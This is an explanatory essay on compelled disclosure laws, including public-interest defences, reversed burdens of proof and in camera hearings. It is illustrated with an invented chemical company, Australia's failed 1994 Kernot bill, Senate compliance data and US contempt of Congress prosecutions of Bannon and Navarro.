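# Compelled disclosure laws with public-interest defences and a reversed burden of proof

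## The parts of a compelled disclosure law

A compelled disclosure law requires someone to hand over information they would rather keep. The holder may be a minister, a public authority or a private company. The recipient is usually a legislature, one of its committees, or a regulator. Examples range from the old power of parliaments to call for papers to the duty of chemical makers to report newly discovered hazards. Almost any such law can be described using five parts: the demand for information, the penalty for refusing it, the ground on which the holder may withhold information, the burden of proving that ground, and the closed hearing to examine the information without publishing it. Few laws contain all five, though an Australian bill of 1994, which never became law, put them in a single section.

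### One refusal, step by step

An invented case shows what each part does. A parliamentary committee investigating safety at chemical plants learns that a company, Tarn Chemicals, has tested how far a cloud of toxic gas would spread if one of its storage tanks burst. The committee wants the test report, and Tarn does not want to hand it over.

The committee begins with an order for production, meaning a demand by a legislature, committee or regulator for named documents or evidence. According to the Australian Senate's guide to its practice, such an order needs binding words, someone it applies to, a deadline and a description of the documents. Tarn's order therefore identifies the company, the report and a date. The words "that there be laid on the table" make an order, while "the Senate calls on the Minister to table" is closer to a request. Under the *Scotland Act 1998*, the Scottish Parliament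 may also require "any person" to produce documents on subjects for which the Scottish Government is responsible, and its Clerk does so by written notice.

Tarn refuses, which triggers the penalty. In some systems the legislature punishes a refusal as contempt of parliament, which means obstructing a legislature, including by disobeying its orders. In others, courts try refusal as a crime. The Scotland Act makes it a crime punishable by a fine or up to three months in prison. A company cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes directors and managers guilty if they consented to the company's offence or brought it about by neglect.

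Tarn justifies its refusal by saying that the report would show a saboteur which tank to attack and show competitors how Tarn runs its process. Sabotage would hurt people who live near the plant, while a competitor's gain would hurt only Tarn. The sabotage argument is a claim of public interest immunity (formerly Crown privilege), which allows a holder to withhold information if disclosing it would harm the public interest. Such claims usually come from ministers and typically concern cabinet discussions, national security or police operations. The Senate has been warier of claims of commercial confidentiality, and since 2003 it has expected ministers who make them to explain the basis, including any commercial harm that disclosure might cause.

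If prosecutors now charge Tarn, the sabotage argument becomes a public-interest defence, which here means a defence for someone who refused to disclose a document. Writers on secrecy often use the phrase for a defence open to someone who leaked one.

At the trial, one side has to show that disclosure would, or would not, help a saboteur. If that burden falls on Tarn, the company has to rely on the report itself, which is its best evidence, but reading it in open court would do the damage Tarn predicts. To avoid this, the judge examines the report in a closed hearing (in camera), with the public and press excluded, and then decides whether Tarn was right to withhold it.

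### Burdens and standards of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. A legal burden is the duty to prove a fact to the required standard, or lose on that point. A party with an evidential burden need only point to enough evidence to raise an issue, which the other side must then disprove. *A common law principle* (Australian Law Reform Commission, 2016) relies on an explanation by Lord Hope, a judge in Britain's highest court at the time. He explained that an accused person with a legal burden must prove the fact, while one with an evidential burden need only raise a reasonable doubt about guilt. A reversed burden falls on the accused or the holder of the information instead of the party prosecuting or demanding the information.

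The required standard of proof also varies. Prosecutors normally have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, a high standard to which courts attach no agreed figure. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Division 13* explains that a defendant who bears a legal burden has to meet a lower standard, the balance of probabilities, which is also the ordinary standard in civil cases. This means showing that something is more likely than not. Lord Simon of Glaisdale put it in 1974 as odds of at least 51 to 49, according to a speech from the UK Supreme Court. That figure is a guide at best, because Australia's *Evidence Act 1995* also requires civil courts to take account of the gravity of the allegations.

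A court has to decide a disputed fact even if it remains unsure. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described the law as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the judge is left in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses on that fact.

Suppose the judge has read Tarn's report and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it would help a saboteur. If Tarn has only an evidential burden, it wins. It has pointed to real evidence, so the prosecution must disprove the danger beyond reasonable doubt, and a 40 per cent chance is a reasonable doubt. If Tarn has the legal burden, it loses, because it must show that the danger is more likely than not. So in a criminal trial, reversing the burden changes the standard of proof as well as who must meet it. This changes the outcome whenever the chance of danger is large enough to raise a reasonable doubt but no greater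 than even.

In a civil case both sides work to the balance of probabilities, so moving the burden matters only when the evidence is evenly matched or missing. Missing evidence is common in disputes over secrets, though, since the party demanding a document has usually not read it. (The arithmetic also simplifies. Whether disclosure would harm the public interest is partly a judgement about which interest matters more, and no probability settles that.)

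Small differences in drafting decide which burden applies. Under the Australian federal rule, set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *13.4 Legal burden of proof*, a defendant has a legal burden only if the law expressly calls it one, requires the defendant to prove the matter, or presumes something unless the contrary is proved. Vaguer wording creates an evidential burden. The Scotland Act gives an accused person a defence if they "prove" a reasonable excuse for refusing. On its face, that wording reverses the legal burden, although the defence covers more than the public interest.

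### Orders for production and standing duties to report

The weakness of an order for production is that somebody must know enough to ask for it. If Tarn's committee had not heard about the test, the report would have stayed in a filing cabinet.

The alternative is a standing duty to report, which is a legal duty to disclose a defined event or risk without being asked. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both tools. Under section 11 (in Title 15 of the US Code), the head of the agency may issue a subpoena, a formal order for testimony or documents. If a company ignores the subpoena, a federal court can order the company to comply, and only disobeying the court's order is punishable as contempt.

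Section 8(e) of the same Act requires disclosure without any request. According to the EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the agency if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that it presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The agency's guidance allows 30 calendar days in most cases, but calls for an immediate telephone report of emergency contamination. Small firms are not exempt. If Tarn's test had shown that the gas was far more poisonous than anyone had thought, Tarn would have had to report that even though no committee had heard of the test.

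A standing duty also has a weakness, because the holder of the information first judges whether the duty applies. The EPA defines a substantial risk by the seriousness of the effect and the fact or probability of its occurrence, and a company can persuade itself that its results fall short. Manufacturers that are unsure sometimes use the voluntary "For Your Information" submissions that the agency accepts. But a company that stays silent may never receive a subpoena, because the agency does not know what to request. Standing duties and subpoenas work best together, because the reports help the regulator ask better questions. The US state laws that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents also impose standing duties.

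### Legislatures and regulators

The recipient matters because legislatures and regulators want information for different purposes. Davis writes in *Obtaining information from an overmighty subject*, a study of how the British Parliament gets information out of private companies, that regulators gather it to enforce the law in their own field. Informing public debate is a central purpose for a parliament but is not a regulator's job, though a regulator may mention compelled material when it explains a fine. A committee that obtains Tarn's report will probably want to quote it, while a regulator may read it and order a stronger tank without making the report public.

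A parliamentary committee can obtain and publicise material that a court has sealed, as one British inquiry showed. A House of Commons committee investigating disinformation wanted internal Facebook emails that a Californian court had ordered the parties to keep private. When Ted Kramer, whose company was in litigation with Facebook, came to London with access to the emails on his computer, the committee ordered him to disclose them and then published a detailed summary on its website. Kramer later swore that he had cooperated under threat of punishment, but Facebook's account, as Davis reports it, suggests a much friendlier arrangement.

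### Three kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" can mean giving a document to a judge, to a committee or regulator in confidence, or to the public. The risks of each are quite different, so arguments about secrecy go wrong when it is unclear which is meant.

A judge reads a disputed document to rule on the claim of secrecy. If the claim succeeds, the document need not be shown to anyone else.

A committee or regulator that receives a document in confidence can use it without publishing it. The Australian Senate sometimes orders a minister to give contested papers to a committee and instructs the committee to receive them in camera or hold them unpublished for a set period. TSCA, also in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, has a more elaborate scheme. A company that wants the EPA to keep a submission confidential must say so when it submits. It must state, among other things, that it has reasonable grounds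 to think publication would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and a company official must certify that the statement is true. For many kinds of information, protection expires after ten years unless the company justifies an extension. Health and safety studies of chemicals on the market get little protection, apart from details such as formulas that would reveal a manufacturing process. A doctor treating an exposed patient can obtain even confidential material by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement.

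Publication is the most drastic kind, because nobody can take it back.

Tarn's sabotage argument is strong against publication, much weaker against a committee that reads the report in private, and weaker still against a single judge. So when a holder says that disclosure would cause harm, it matters who would read the report. Privacy is harder to guarantee in a legislature than in a court, however. Davis notes that a witness may ask a British committee to take evidence in private but has no legal right to insist, because the committee decides. The 1994 bill would have left committees that freedom. A court would have ruled only on disclosure to the committee because, as the Senate's Clerk argued in advice on the *Parliamentary Privileges Amendment (Enforcement of Lawful Orders) bill 1994*, conditions on later publication would have had judges supervising the legislature.

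### How the parts depend on one another

The Australian Senate's formal power to order documents is about as strong as such a power can be. The Senate's guide recognises no exempt class of documents, and the Senate can treat refusal as contempt. Yet the Centre for Public Integrity's *Still Shrouded in Secrecy* (2025) found that compliance with the Senate's orders fell from 92 per cent in the parliament of 1993–96 to about a third in that of 2022–25. The Centre, a research institute, blames claims of public interest immunity that ministers make without any independent check. It counted 142 such claims in 1,040 days under the government of 2022–25, against 47 in 1,014 days under its predecessor.

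The Centre's figures treat partial compliance as non-compliance and do not separate the claims the Senate accepted from those it disputed. The Centre says that all the claims might be valid. The number of claims will also rise if the Senate makes more orders. Still, nobody outside government can tell a valid claim from an invalid one under this arrangement, which is a serious defect whatever the true proportion. The penalty is also weak in practice. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Public interest immunity*, once a minister claims immunity, the Senate has usually not tried to enforce production beyond causing the government political damage. A minister who expects neither a test of the claim nor a punishment has little reason to hand over anything embarrassing.

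The opposite mistake is a strict duty to disclose with no adequate ground for secrecy. US clean air law gave certain facilities until June 21, 1999 to submit risk management plans to the EPA. These plans resembled Tarn's report in that they included analyses of what an accidental release could do beyond the site. FindLaw's *Don't Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* describes the subsequent worry that publishing some of this information would expose the plants to terrorism. On August 5, about six weeks after the deadline, President Clinton signed a law that limited public access to the analyses, according to an EPA fact sheet from the time. The companies still had to file them with the agency.

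According to the EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* page, the agency and the Justice Department then wrote detailed rules on who could see what. The result falls between confidential filing and full publication. *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* reports that the public can read the analyses in 55 federal reading rooms but may not photocopy or remove them, and that each reader may see those for no more than ten facilities a month. These rules let a resident look up a nearby plant in an afternoon but limit anyone compiling a list of targets to 120 plants a year.

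## The Australian bill of 1994, clause by clause

The 1994 bill arose from the government's refusal to give documents to a select committee of the Australian Senate. The committee was examining government decisions of 1991 and 1993 on foreign ownership of the Fairfax newspaper group, and wanted documents from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the Treasurer on such purchases. According to the Senate bulletin *For the sitting period 14 to 24 March 1994* (1994), the government in effect claimed executive privilege (also called public interest immunity) and instructed a public servant not to provide the documents.

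The Senate could fine or jail people for contempt, but the Treasurer sat in the House of Representatives, which would probably have protected him. That left the Board's Executive Member, who was the wrong person to punish because the official was following the Treasurer's instructions. Cheryl Kernot, the leader of a small party called the Australian Democrats, had drawn heavy criticism for refusing to rule out penalties against the official. On 23 March 1994 she offered the Senate an alternative, the Parliamentary Privileges Amendment (Enforcement of Lawful Orders) Bill.

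The House of Representatives Committee of Privileges' *Report concerning proposal to transfer to the Federal Court certain responsibilities* (1994) reprints the bill and the speech in which Kernot introduced it. She told senators that the problem was decades old and had affected both sides of politics in opposition. The Coalition had failed to get evidence about the Whitlam government's attempt to raise loans through unofficial channels, and Labor had failed to get documents about tax avoidance under the Fraser government. The Senate could retaliate by blocking government bills, but Kernot thought this was the wrong way to enforce accountability.

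However, the Australian Senate's *For the sitting period 3 to 12 May 1994* (1994), another of the bulletins, describes such refusals as few but controversial. That fits the high compliance rate the Centre for Public Integrity later found for that parliament.

### Section 11A in order

The bill would have added one section, 11A, with twelve subsections, to the *Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987*. The Act already confined contempt to improper interference with a House, its committees or its members, and let the courts try some contempts, such as threatening a witness, as ordinary crimes. Section 11A would have let them try disobedience of an order in the same way.

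Subsections (1) to (3) give the Federal Court jurisdiction that only the High Court shares. A single judge can hear a case, or refer a legal question or the whole matter to a full bench. Harry Evans, then Clerk of the Senate, explained in his advice to the Senate's privileges committee that a case would go straight to a superior court, with no preliminary hearing and no jury. Evans also told the committee that he had helped to frame the bill, so he is the best guide to what its drafters meant but not a neutral judge of its critics.

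Subsection (4) makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order of a House or a committee without reasonable excuse. A person faces a $5,000 fine or prison, and a corporation faces a $25,000 fine. Kernot described these as the Act's standard penalties. The standard prison term was six months, according to the article *Parliamentary Inquiries and Government Witnesses* (1995) by Lindell, a Melbourne legal scholar who supported the bill. Anyone could commit the offence, including a private company, although Kernot's main target was the government.

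P. D. Connolly, a Queen's Counsel, wanted to delete the word "lawful" so that judges could not question the legality of parliament's orders. Evans replied that no court would enforce an unlawful order, whatever the statute's wording. He saw the word as a signal that judges should settle some open questions if they arose, such as whether a federal House could compel state politicians or investigate subjects on which the federal parliament cannot legislate. He also defended the phrase "without reasonable excuse", because nobody can list every good excuse in advance.

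Subsection (5) is the main enforcement provision. Once the prosecution has proved the offence, the court must make whatever orders are necessary to stop it continuing or happening again. In practice the judge would order the defendant to hand over the documents, and a defendant who still refused would be in contempt of court. A company therefore could not keep a valuable secret by paying $25,000 once, which it might otherwise be happy to do.

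Somebody had suggested to Kernot that the first refusal should carry no penalty, and that only defiance of the court's order should be punishable. The US subpoena power over chemical companies works roughly like that. She objected that anyone could then ignore a committee without penalty and wait for the House to sue. If a penalty seemed harsh in a particular case, the judge could suspend it.

Subsection (6) weakens Kernot's argument. If a federal official disobeys an order because a minister told them to, the court makes its orders but does not convict or punish the official. This was fair to officials, who would otherwise have gone to prison for obeying a minister. But it also meant that the government, the holder Kernot most wanted to reach, might face no penalty for its first refusal.

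The bill's two backers seem to have disagreed about whether the Senate could have prosecuted the minister. Kernot did not extend the bill's protection to company employees because an executive who told staff to refuse would lack parliamentary privilege, "unlike the minister", and so would be open to enforcement. Evans presumed that such a statute could apply to members of both Houses, even if neither House could punish the other's members for contempt. On his view, the Senate could perhaps have ordered the Treasurer to produce the documents and prosecuted him for refusing. The bill left out state officials because nobody had settled whether federal committees could compel them, and Evans did not want to prejudge the question.

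Subsection (7) contains the public-interest defence, which applies only to orders to give evidence or disclose a document. The defendant has to prove both that disclosure would be "substantially prejudicial to the public interest" and that the public interest in the free conduct of parliamentary inquiries does not outweigh that prejudice.

Under the first requirement, Tarn Chemicals, the invented company with the gas-cloud test, could not rely on the argument that competitors would profit unless it showed that the public would suffer too. The risk of sabotage might meet this requirement. Tarn would then have to show that the risk was at least as weighty as the committee's need for the report. Tarn would win if the two were exactly equal, because the committee's need would not outweigh the harm. If the judge could not tell which was weightier, Tarn would lose, because the burden of proof is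 on the defendant. Evans said the drafters had kept the test as close as possible to the one courts already used for public interest immunity in ordinary litigation.

Subsection (8) requires the judge to hear the disputed evidence or examine the document in camera. Subsection (9) makes disclosing that material without the court's permission a separate offence, punishable by the same fines. Under subsection (10), this secrecy does not stop anyone from giving the evidence or document to a House or a committee.

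The barrister A. J. Morris raised a good objection to the last of these rules. He wanted the judge to consider how a committee would treat the document after receiving it. Evans refused to have judges supervise the legislature in this way, and asked what remedy a court could offer if a House broke its conditions. His answer protects the Houses, but the judge must then estimate the harm from disclosure without knowing whether a dozen senators or the whole country will read the document.

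Subsection (11) prevents double punishment. Once a prosecution has begun, a House cannot impose its own fine or prison sentence for the same offence, and the wording makes no exception for an acquittal. The US Congress did not accept such a limit when it made contempt a crime. Morris worried that a government with a majority in the House of Representatives could get round the Senate by having the House make a similar order. Evans replied that a similar order is not the same order, so the Senate could still prosecute over its own.

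Subsection (12) allowed only a person authorised by resolution of the relevant House to bring a prosecution under subsection (4). This kept the decision away from any prosecutor who answered to a minister. But if a joint committee had made the order, both Houses had to agree, so any government with a majority in the lower house could in practice veto the prosecution.

### No ruling without a defendant

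Under section 11A, a judge reads a disputed document only when someone is on trial for withholding it. A minister or company with an honest but doubtful claim cannot ask for a ruling in advance. They must either hand over the document and lose the secret, or refuse and find out afterwards whether they have committed a crime. The House also cannot find out whether the claim is valid without first accusing someone. When a minister is responsible for the refusal, the defendant will often be the official whom subsection (6) was meant to protect, and who must still go through a trial to avoid conviction.

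The reason for this arrangement was constitutional. The High Court reads the Australian constitution as barring parliament from giving federal courts non-judicial work. Trying a crime and ruling on a defence are plainly judicial, but settling a dispute between a Senate committee and a minister outside a criminal trial might not be. Evans thought that separating the secrecy claim from a criminal defence would invite a challenge.

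That fear may have been exaggerated. Lindell thought a court was unlikely to hold that ruling on such claims was inherently non-judicial, since judges already do something very similar when the government resists producing documents in a lawsuit. If he was right, parliament could perhaps have provided for a simple application to the court, with no one accused of an offence. Nobody tested the point, because the bill went no further.

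Professor G. McCarry, a witness before the Senate committee, proposed something between the two. As Evans understood it, a public servant who received an order would commit no offence until 14 days had passed without a minister lodging a "claim for privilege". If a minister lodged one, the court would presumably decide it. This would have spared the official most of the dilemma and made the minister accountable for the secrecy.

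Evans found three difficulties. First, the government might dispute the lawfulness of the order without claiming privilege, which would leave the official as exposed as before. Second, a minister might tell the official to disobey but make no claim, leaving the House to take the blame for prosecuting. Third, the scheme separated the claim from a criminal defence, which carried the constitutional risk just described. The first looks like a drafting problem, since the minister's 14 days could also have covered challenges to the order. The second is more fundamental, because the procedure doesn't help if a minister chooses not to make a claim.

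McCarry clarified in evidence that an official would have to obey any order the government did not contest, and that rules against victimisation would protect the official. Evans replied that the 1987 Act already made it a crime to interfere with a witness and that he could not see how to strengthen those provisions. He also objected that McCarry's version would allow a prosecution without a vote of the House. Contempt means obstructing a House, and he thought the House was the best judge of whether anyone had obstructed it.

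Evans raised a problem with requiring a vote, and said he was surprised that no other submitter had noticed it. The House would have to debate a resolution before prosecuting, and that debate could become a kind of preliminary trial that complicated or even prejudiced the real one. He suggested that the Houses get independent advice on whether a case could proceed, and perhaps limit the debate. The risk may have been modest, because a judge sitting without a jury is harder to prejudice than jurors are. But members angry enough to prosecute a minister's official would have found it hard to avoid discussing the evidence.

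### Too vague for a court?

Morris's main complaint was that "the public interest" gave the judge too much discretion. Weighing broad questions of policy is typically a job for politicians, so a court doing it might be exercising a non-judicial power. He suggested clearer criteria, such as whether disclosure would prejudice defence or national security. Other options were to tie the bill to the existing law of public interest immunity in court proceedings or to give the job to an independent commission.

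Evans rejected all of them. He argued that harm to national security is no more precise than harm to the public interest and covers fewer subjects. The existing case law, he said, was too subtle to write into a statute, and judges could change it at any time. A commission would need the same enforcement powers as a court, which would in effect make it a new court.

Lindell supported the bill but agreed with Morris on this point. He thought a court might need objective criteria, and that a list of relevant factors, such as defence, would probably be enough to save the law from challenge. This seems the better view. "National security" is vague, as Evans said, but ministers and companies could at least have learned from a list which kinds of harm a judge would take seriously. That guidance would have mattered more here than in most laws, because a holder who guessed wrong would have committed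 an offence.

### Judges, politics and the powers of parliament

Most opponents objected to sending these disputes to court at all. The government's submission, which Kim Beazley lodged with the House of Representatives committee, argued that relations between parliament and ministers are political and that judges are not equipped to settle them. It also argued, more shrewdly, that the Houses hesitate to use their own powers because those powers are so severe, and that this hesitation imposes discipline. Going to court would be much easier, so senators might bring one case after another to test how far they could push. Gareth Evans, who led the government in the Senate (and is not to be confused with the Clerk), preferred to rely on what he called the "court of public opinion".

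Lindell rejected that last idea. He argued that voters are unlikely to decide an election on whether a minister should have released a particular file, and that they can hardly judge the matter if the government controls what they know about it. He also pointed out that Australian judges already rule on politically charged questions without losing their reputation for impartiality.

The Fairfax affair supplied some evidence for his side. The unsuccessful bidders for the newspapers were in litigation with the Fairfax receivers, and the government claimed public interest immunity over documents in that case too. According to Lindell, it appears that Justice Sheppard of the Federal Court rejected the claim for a number of the documents that the Senate had wanted. The Australian Senate's *For the sitting period 23 August to 1 September 1994* (1994) records that the Senate then pursued the documents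 provided to the court. So a Federal Court judge had already shown that he could assess some of these papers, though he was weighing secrecy against the needs of a lawsuit, and a judge under section 11A would have weighed it against the needs of a Senate inquiry. Lindell accepted that the tasks differed but thought them close enough.

Other critics thought the bill gave up too much of parliament's power. The Administrative Law Section of the Law Institute of Victoria argued that parliament already had all the powers it needed, and that the new procedure would only make them weaker and harder to use. The Section reasoned that ministers are subordinate to parliament, so an official should obey the House, and any superior who punished the official for doing so would be in contempt. Ken Coghill, a former Speaker of Victoria's lower house, wanted a presumption in favour of disclosure, with the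 Houses deciding on exceptions and sending officers to search for and seize documents if necessary.

Harry Evans agreed with much of this as constitutional theory but thought it useless in practice. He called the bill "a monument to the constitutional drift", meaning the long movement of power from parliament to ministers. A century earlier, he wrote, ministers would not have dared to defy an elected House. Now they did so freely, but they would still obey a judge, so the bill tried to use the courts' authority. He wanted the Houses to keep their formal powers so that they might get back into the habit of using them.

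He added that the bill might be less of a concession than it seemed. A person whom a House punished for contempt could probably already ask a court whether the conduct met the 1987 Act's definition of contempt, and the court might then consider public interest immunity. The bill would only bring the question before a judge sooner.

Evans had the stronger argument on the practical point. The critics were defending the Houses' power to fine or imprison, but the government itself observed in its submission that neither House had been willing to use that power in an unresolved dispute of this kind.

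### The two committees

The Senate's Committee of Privileges reported on 19 September 1994 and recommended that the bill not proceed. The Australian Senate's *For the sitting period 19 to 22 September 1994* (1994) reports that virtually all the committee's witnesses thought it unwise to let courts rule on secrecy claims against parliament, and that the committee concluded each House should continue to deal with such claims itself. If an official disobeyed an order on a minister's instructions, the House could take whatever action it thought appropriate under its contempt powers. This existing position had led to the bill, and the recommendation left the official as exposed as before.

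Kernot responded by giving notice of a motion for a committee of party leaders, who would read the Fairfax documents in camera and apply a balancing test much like section 11A's to whether they should be published. This plan didn't require a judge or a defendant, but the government would have to let its political opponents read the papers.

The House of Representatives committee, which had begun a parallel inquiry in June, reported on 6 December. It was more sympathetic to an independent referee, admitting that the idea "certainly has an appeal". But letting the Federal Court decide would have been a concession that neither House had ever made, and the committee feared that the court would be badly equipped for such disputes and would be drawn into politics. In its members' experience, serious conflict was rare and compromises usually worked, such as a confidential briefing or permission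 to read a document without keeping it. They were not convinced that the bill's benefits outweighed the widespread concern about it.

That finding rested on little evidence. The inquiry received three written submissions, none in favour, though the committee also had the evidence given to its Senate counterpart. Compromise works well when ministers want it, but Kernot had written her bill for cases in which they did not. The committee suggested a milder remedy, an independent adviser to give non-binding opinions on disputed documents. A Senate dispute in 1982 had produced the same proposal.

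The Australian Senate's list of privileges reports includes a further report on the bill in March 1995, after a separate reference about a matter called Casselden Place. The Senate noted that report and took the bill no further. The constitutional scholar Twomey (2017) describes the proposal as "roundly rejected". She writes that in practice governments still withhold whatever documents they want for as long as they think they can get away with it politically.

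### Later proposals

Later Australian proposals have mostly not involved judges. *Dispute over tabling NBN document* (2010) quotes a dissenting committee report that proposed having the Information Commissioner advise the President of the Senate on immunity claims. John McMillan had suggested the idea while he was Commonwealth Ombudsman, and he later became Information Commissioner. The Senate has also written its own rules, including a 2009 order on immunity claims that the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 109* lists among the documents officials should know before they give evidence. In a submission to the Parliament of Tasmania, the Senate discussed the 1994 bill and said it was still not persuaded that a single process would suit every case.

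The closest parallel to the Kernot bill is British. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* describes how Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, defied a House of Commons committee and showed how weak its threats were. Two joint committees had considered the problem, in 1999 and 2013, and reached broadly contradictory conclusions.

After the Cummings case, the Commons privileges committee drafted a bill to make it a crime to ignore, without reasonable excuse, a committee's summons to attend or produce papers. The UK Parliament's *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* explains that the revised draft cut the maximum sentence from two years to six months, the same as the standard term in Australia's 1987 Act, and let the Speaker issue the summons. Under the revised draft, a witness who attended but gave unsatisfactory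 answers would not commit the offence. The Kernot bill also used the phrase "reasonable excuse", but it added a specific test for weighing secrecy against the needs of an inquiry. The committee left the House of Commons to decide what to do with its draft.

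## What happens when disclosure is refused

A holder who refuses to disclose faces consequences only if somebody decides to act on the refusal. A legislature can punish the holder directly, refer the case to prosecutors, or sue for the documents. A regulator can usually impose a fine.

| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | What the refuser risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt of parliament (Australia) | A member of the House concerned | That House | Up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to $5,000 for a person or $25,000 for a company |
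| Criminal contempt of Congress (US) | A committee, then the full House or Senate | Federal prosecutors, then a grand jury and a trial jury | One to twelve months in prison and a fine |
| Civil enforcement of a Senate subpoena (US) | A committee, then the full Senate | A federal judge | Court sanctions that can last until the refuser complies |
| Regulator's fine (Australia, Britain) | The regulator | The regulator, subject to challenge in court | A fine, which may grow daily |

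### Punishment by the legislature

The Australian Senate's *Parliamentary privilege*, a chapter of its manual of practice, describes how a contempt case proceeds. A senator writes to the President, the Senate's presiding officer, who considers whether the conduct substantially obstructed the Senate and whether another remedy exists. If the complaint passes this review, the Senate can refer it to the Privileges Committee. Witnesses before the committee may bring lawyers and cross-examine other witnesses whose evidence concerns them. The committee can only make recommendations, so the Senate decides whether a contempt occurred and chooses the penalty, after seven days' notice of the motion.

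Under the Australian Parliament's 1987 Act, a House can impose prison or a fine, but not both. A fine is a debt that the House can recover in court. If the House chooses prison, it must state the particulars of the offence so that a judge can check whether the conduct was a contempt. A fixed sentence is not ideal for extracting a document, because the prisoner will be released whether or not they comply. But a House can let its presiding officer order early release, which would give a prisoner some reason to cooperate.

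The Senate has hardly used these powers. Its list of proven contempts runs from 1971 to 2001, and none is for refusing to produce documents. Nearly all concern leaks of committee papers or reprisals against people who gave information. The Senate imposed a penalty in only two cases, both times a reprimand. The two federal Houses have imprisoned only two people for contempt, both for trying to intimidate a member of the House of Representatives in 1955.

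The chapter defends this restraint on the grounds that a court would probably convict and punish people whom a House would let off with a warning, and that the Houses now keep their powers for important cases. That is a good reason not to prosecute someone for a minor leak, but it does not help a House that needs a document and has no credible way of getting it.

The Fairfax affair showed that the Senate can't punish a minister who sits in the other House. But a House has more power over its own members. For example, the upper house of New South Wales suspended the state Treasurer, one of its members, when he failed to produce documents it had ordered, and the courts upheld its power to suspend him.

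The British House of Commons has let its powers decay further. By Davis's account, it last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned a non-member in 1880. In April 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings in his absence for defying a committee. Less than four months later Boris Johnson, the new prime minister, appointed him an adviser.

### Compliance with Senate orders

The Point (2025) explains that the consequences are political when an Australian government refuses a Senate order. The Senate can stop voting on the government's bills, which is a serious threat. It can also take away ministers' seats at the central table, a minor penalty that ministers apparently still care about. In 2025 the government withheld a review of appointments to public sector boards, and the Senate responded by extending Question Time, the session in which ministers answer questions.

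Most disputes begin with milder steps, which take months. In November 2025 the Senate ordered documents about whether the government had expected a constitutional challenge to its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The communications minister, Anika Wells, had until December 12 but claimed public interest immunity, saying disclosure would damage the government's position in two High Court cases. According to iTnews' *Gov faces Senate wrath over social media ban secrecy*, Senator Fatima Payman, who had moved the order, planned a second motion with a new deadline of February 6. If that failed, she might require the minister's representative in the Senate to explain the refusal.

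The Centre for Public Integrity put compliance with orders at 92 per cent for 1993–96, and the rate had fallen by about half before the most recent drop. In *Senate Speech*, the opposition senator Scarr quoted rates of 48.7 per cent for the 2019–22 parliament and 32.8 per cent for the 2022–25 parliament. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, replied to such criticism that her government had complied with more orders than any other in history.

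Both sides may be right. The Centre attributes 61.0 per cent of non-compliance in 2019–22 to immunity claims, and 67.9 per cent in 2022–25. Combined with the compliance rates and the Centre's counts of 47 and 142 claims, these figures imply that the government obeyed about 73 of roughly 150 orders in the earlier parliament and about 102 of roughly 311 in the later one, excluding orders for documents that did not exist. The Senate made about twice as many orders in the later parliament, so it won more often even though its success rate fell by a third.

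The same figures imply that in 2022–25 the government did not fully comply with roughly 67 orders and did not claim immunity for them, so a better way to test immunity claims would not help with those orders.

Orders still produce useful information. The Point traces both AusTender, the website that lists Australian government contracts, and the prompt publication of greenhouse gas figures to Senate orders. Both involve routine data, which a government can release without much political harm.

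### Criminal referral in the United States

In 1857 the US Congress made it a crime to refuse testimony or documents to either chamber or its committees. According to the Australian Senate's chapter, Congress wanted penalties that could last beyond a session. Congress kept its own power to punish contempt but now prefers the statute.

The offence is in section 192 of Title 2 of the US Code, and section 194 sets out the procedure. If a witness refuses to comply with a committee's subpoena, the committee can ask its full chamber to vote for a contempt referral. If the vote passes, the presiding officer sends the case to the chief federal prosecutor in Washington. Under section 194, this prosecutor has a duty to bring the case before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to indict. But the Justice Department, which is part of the executive, has long maintained that it may decline to do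 so.

The contempt of Congress statute is nearly useless against a sitting administration because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. In June 2024 the House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt for withholding recordings of an interview with President Biden. The Justice Department, which Garland ran, declined to prosecute him.

The department is more willing to prosecute a previous president's advisers. The House referred four associates of Donald Trump for prosecution after they defied the committee investigating the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Under Biden, the department charged Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro but not Mark Meadows or Dan Scavino.

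Bannon argued that a lawyer for Trump had told him the former president was invoking executive privilege, the American counterpart of public interest immunity. CBS News' *Supreme Court clears path for dismissal of Steve Bannon's contempt of Congress* notes that Bannon was a private citizen during the events in question. The trial judge barred him from using the privilege argument or his lawyer's advice as a defence. A jury convicted him in 2022, an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2024, and he spent four months in prison that year.

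After Trump returned to office, the department moved to drop the case in February 2026, citing its "prosecutorial discretion" (Fritze, *Supreme Court clears path for Trump’s DOJ to dismiss criminal case*, 2026). The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling in April so that the lower courts could consider the request. But the trial judge, a Trump appointee, declined on August 26 to dismiss the conviction, at least for now (ABC News, *Judge declines to dismiss Steve Bannon's criminal contempt conviction*, 2026; Associated Press, *Judge, for now, refuses to dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction*, 2026).

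A jury convicted Navarro in September 2023, and he too served four months. The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court sides with Steve Bannon* reports that the department later stopped defending that verdict as well. The appeals court refused to appoint anyone else to defend it, so only Navarro's lawyer argued at the hearing in December 2025. The lawyer would normally have had a chance to reply, but MS NOW's *Peter Navarro had a ‘very strange’ hearing in his contempt appeal* reports that a judge said there was "nothing to rebut".

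The judges nevertheless unanimously upheld Navarro's convictions in July 2026 because he could not prove that Trump had invoked executive privilege, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds White House adviser Peter Navarro’s contempt of Congress convictions* (2026). He had also conceded that the privilege would not have excused completely ignoring the subpoena. His lawyer said he would continue to appeal.

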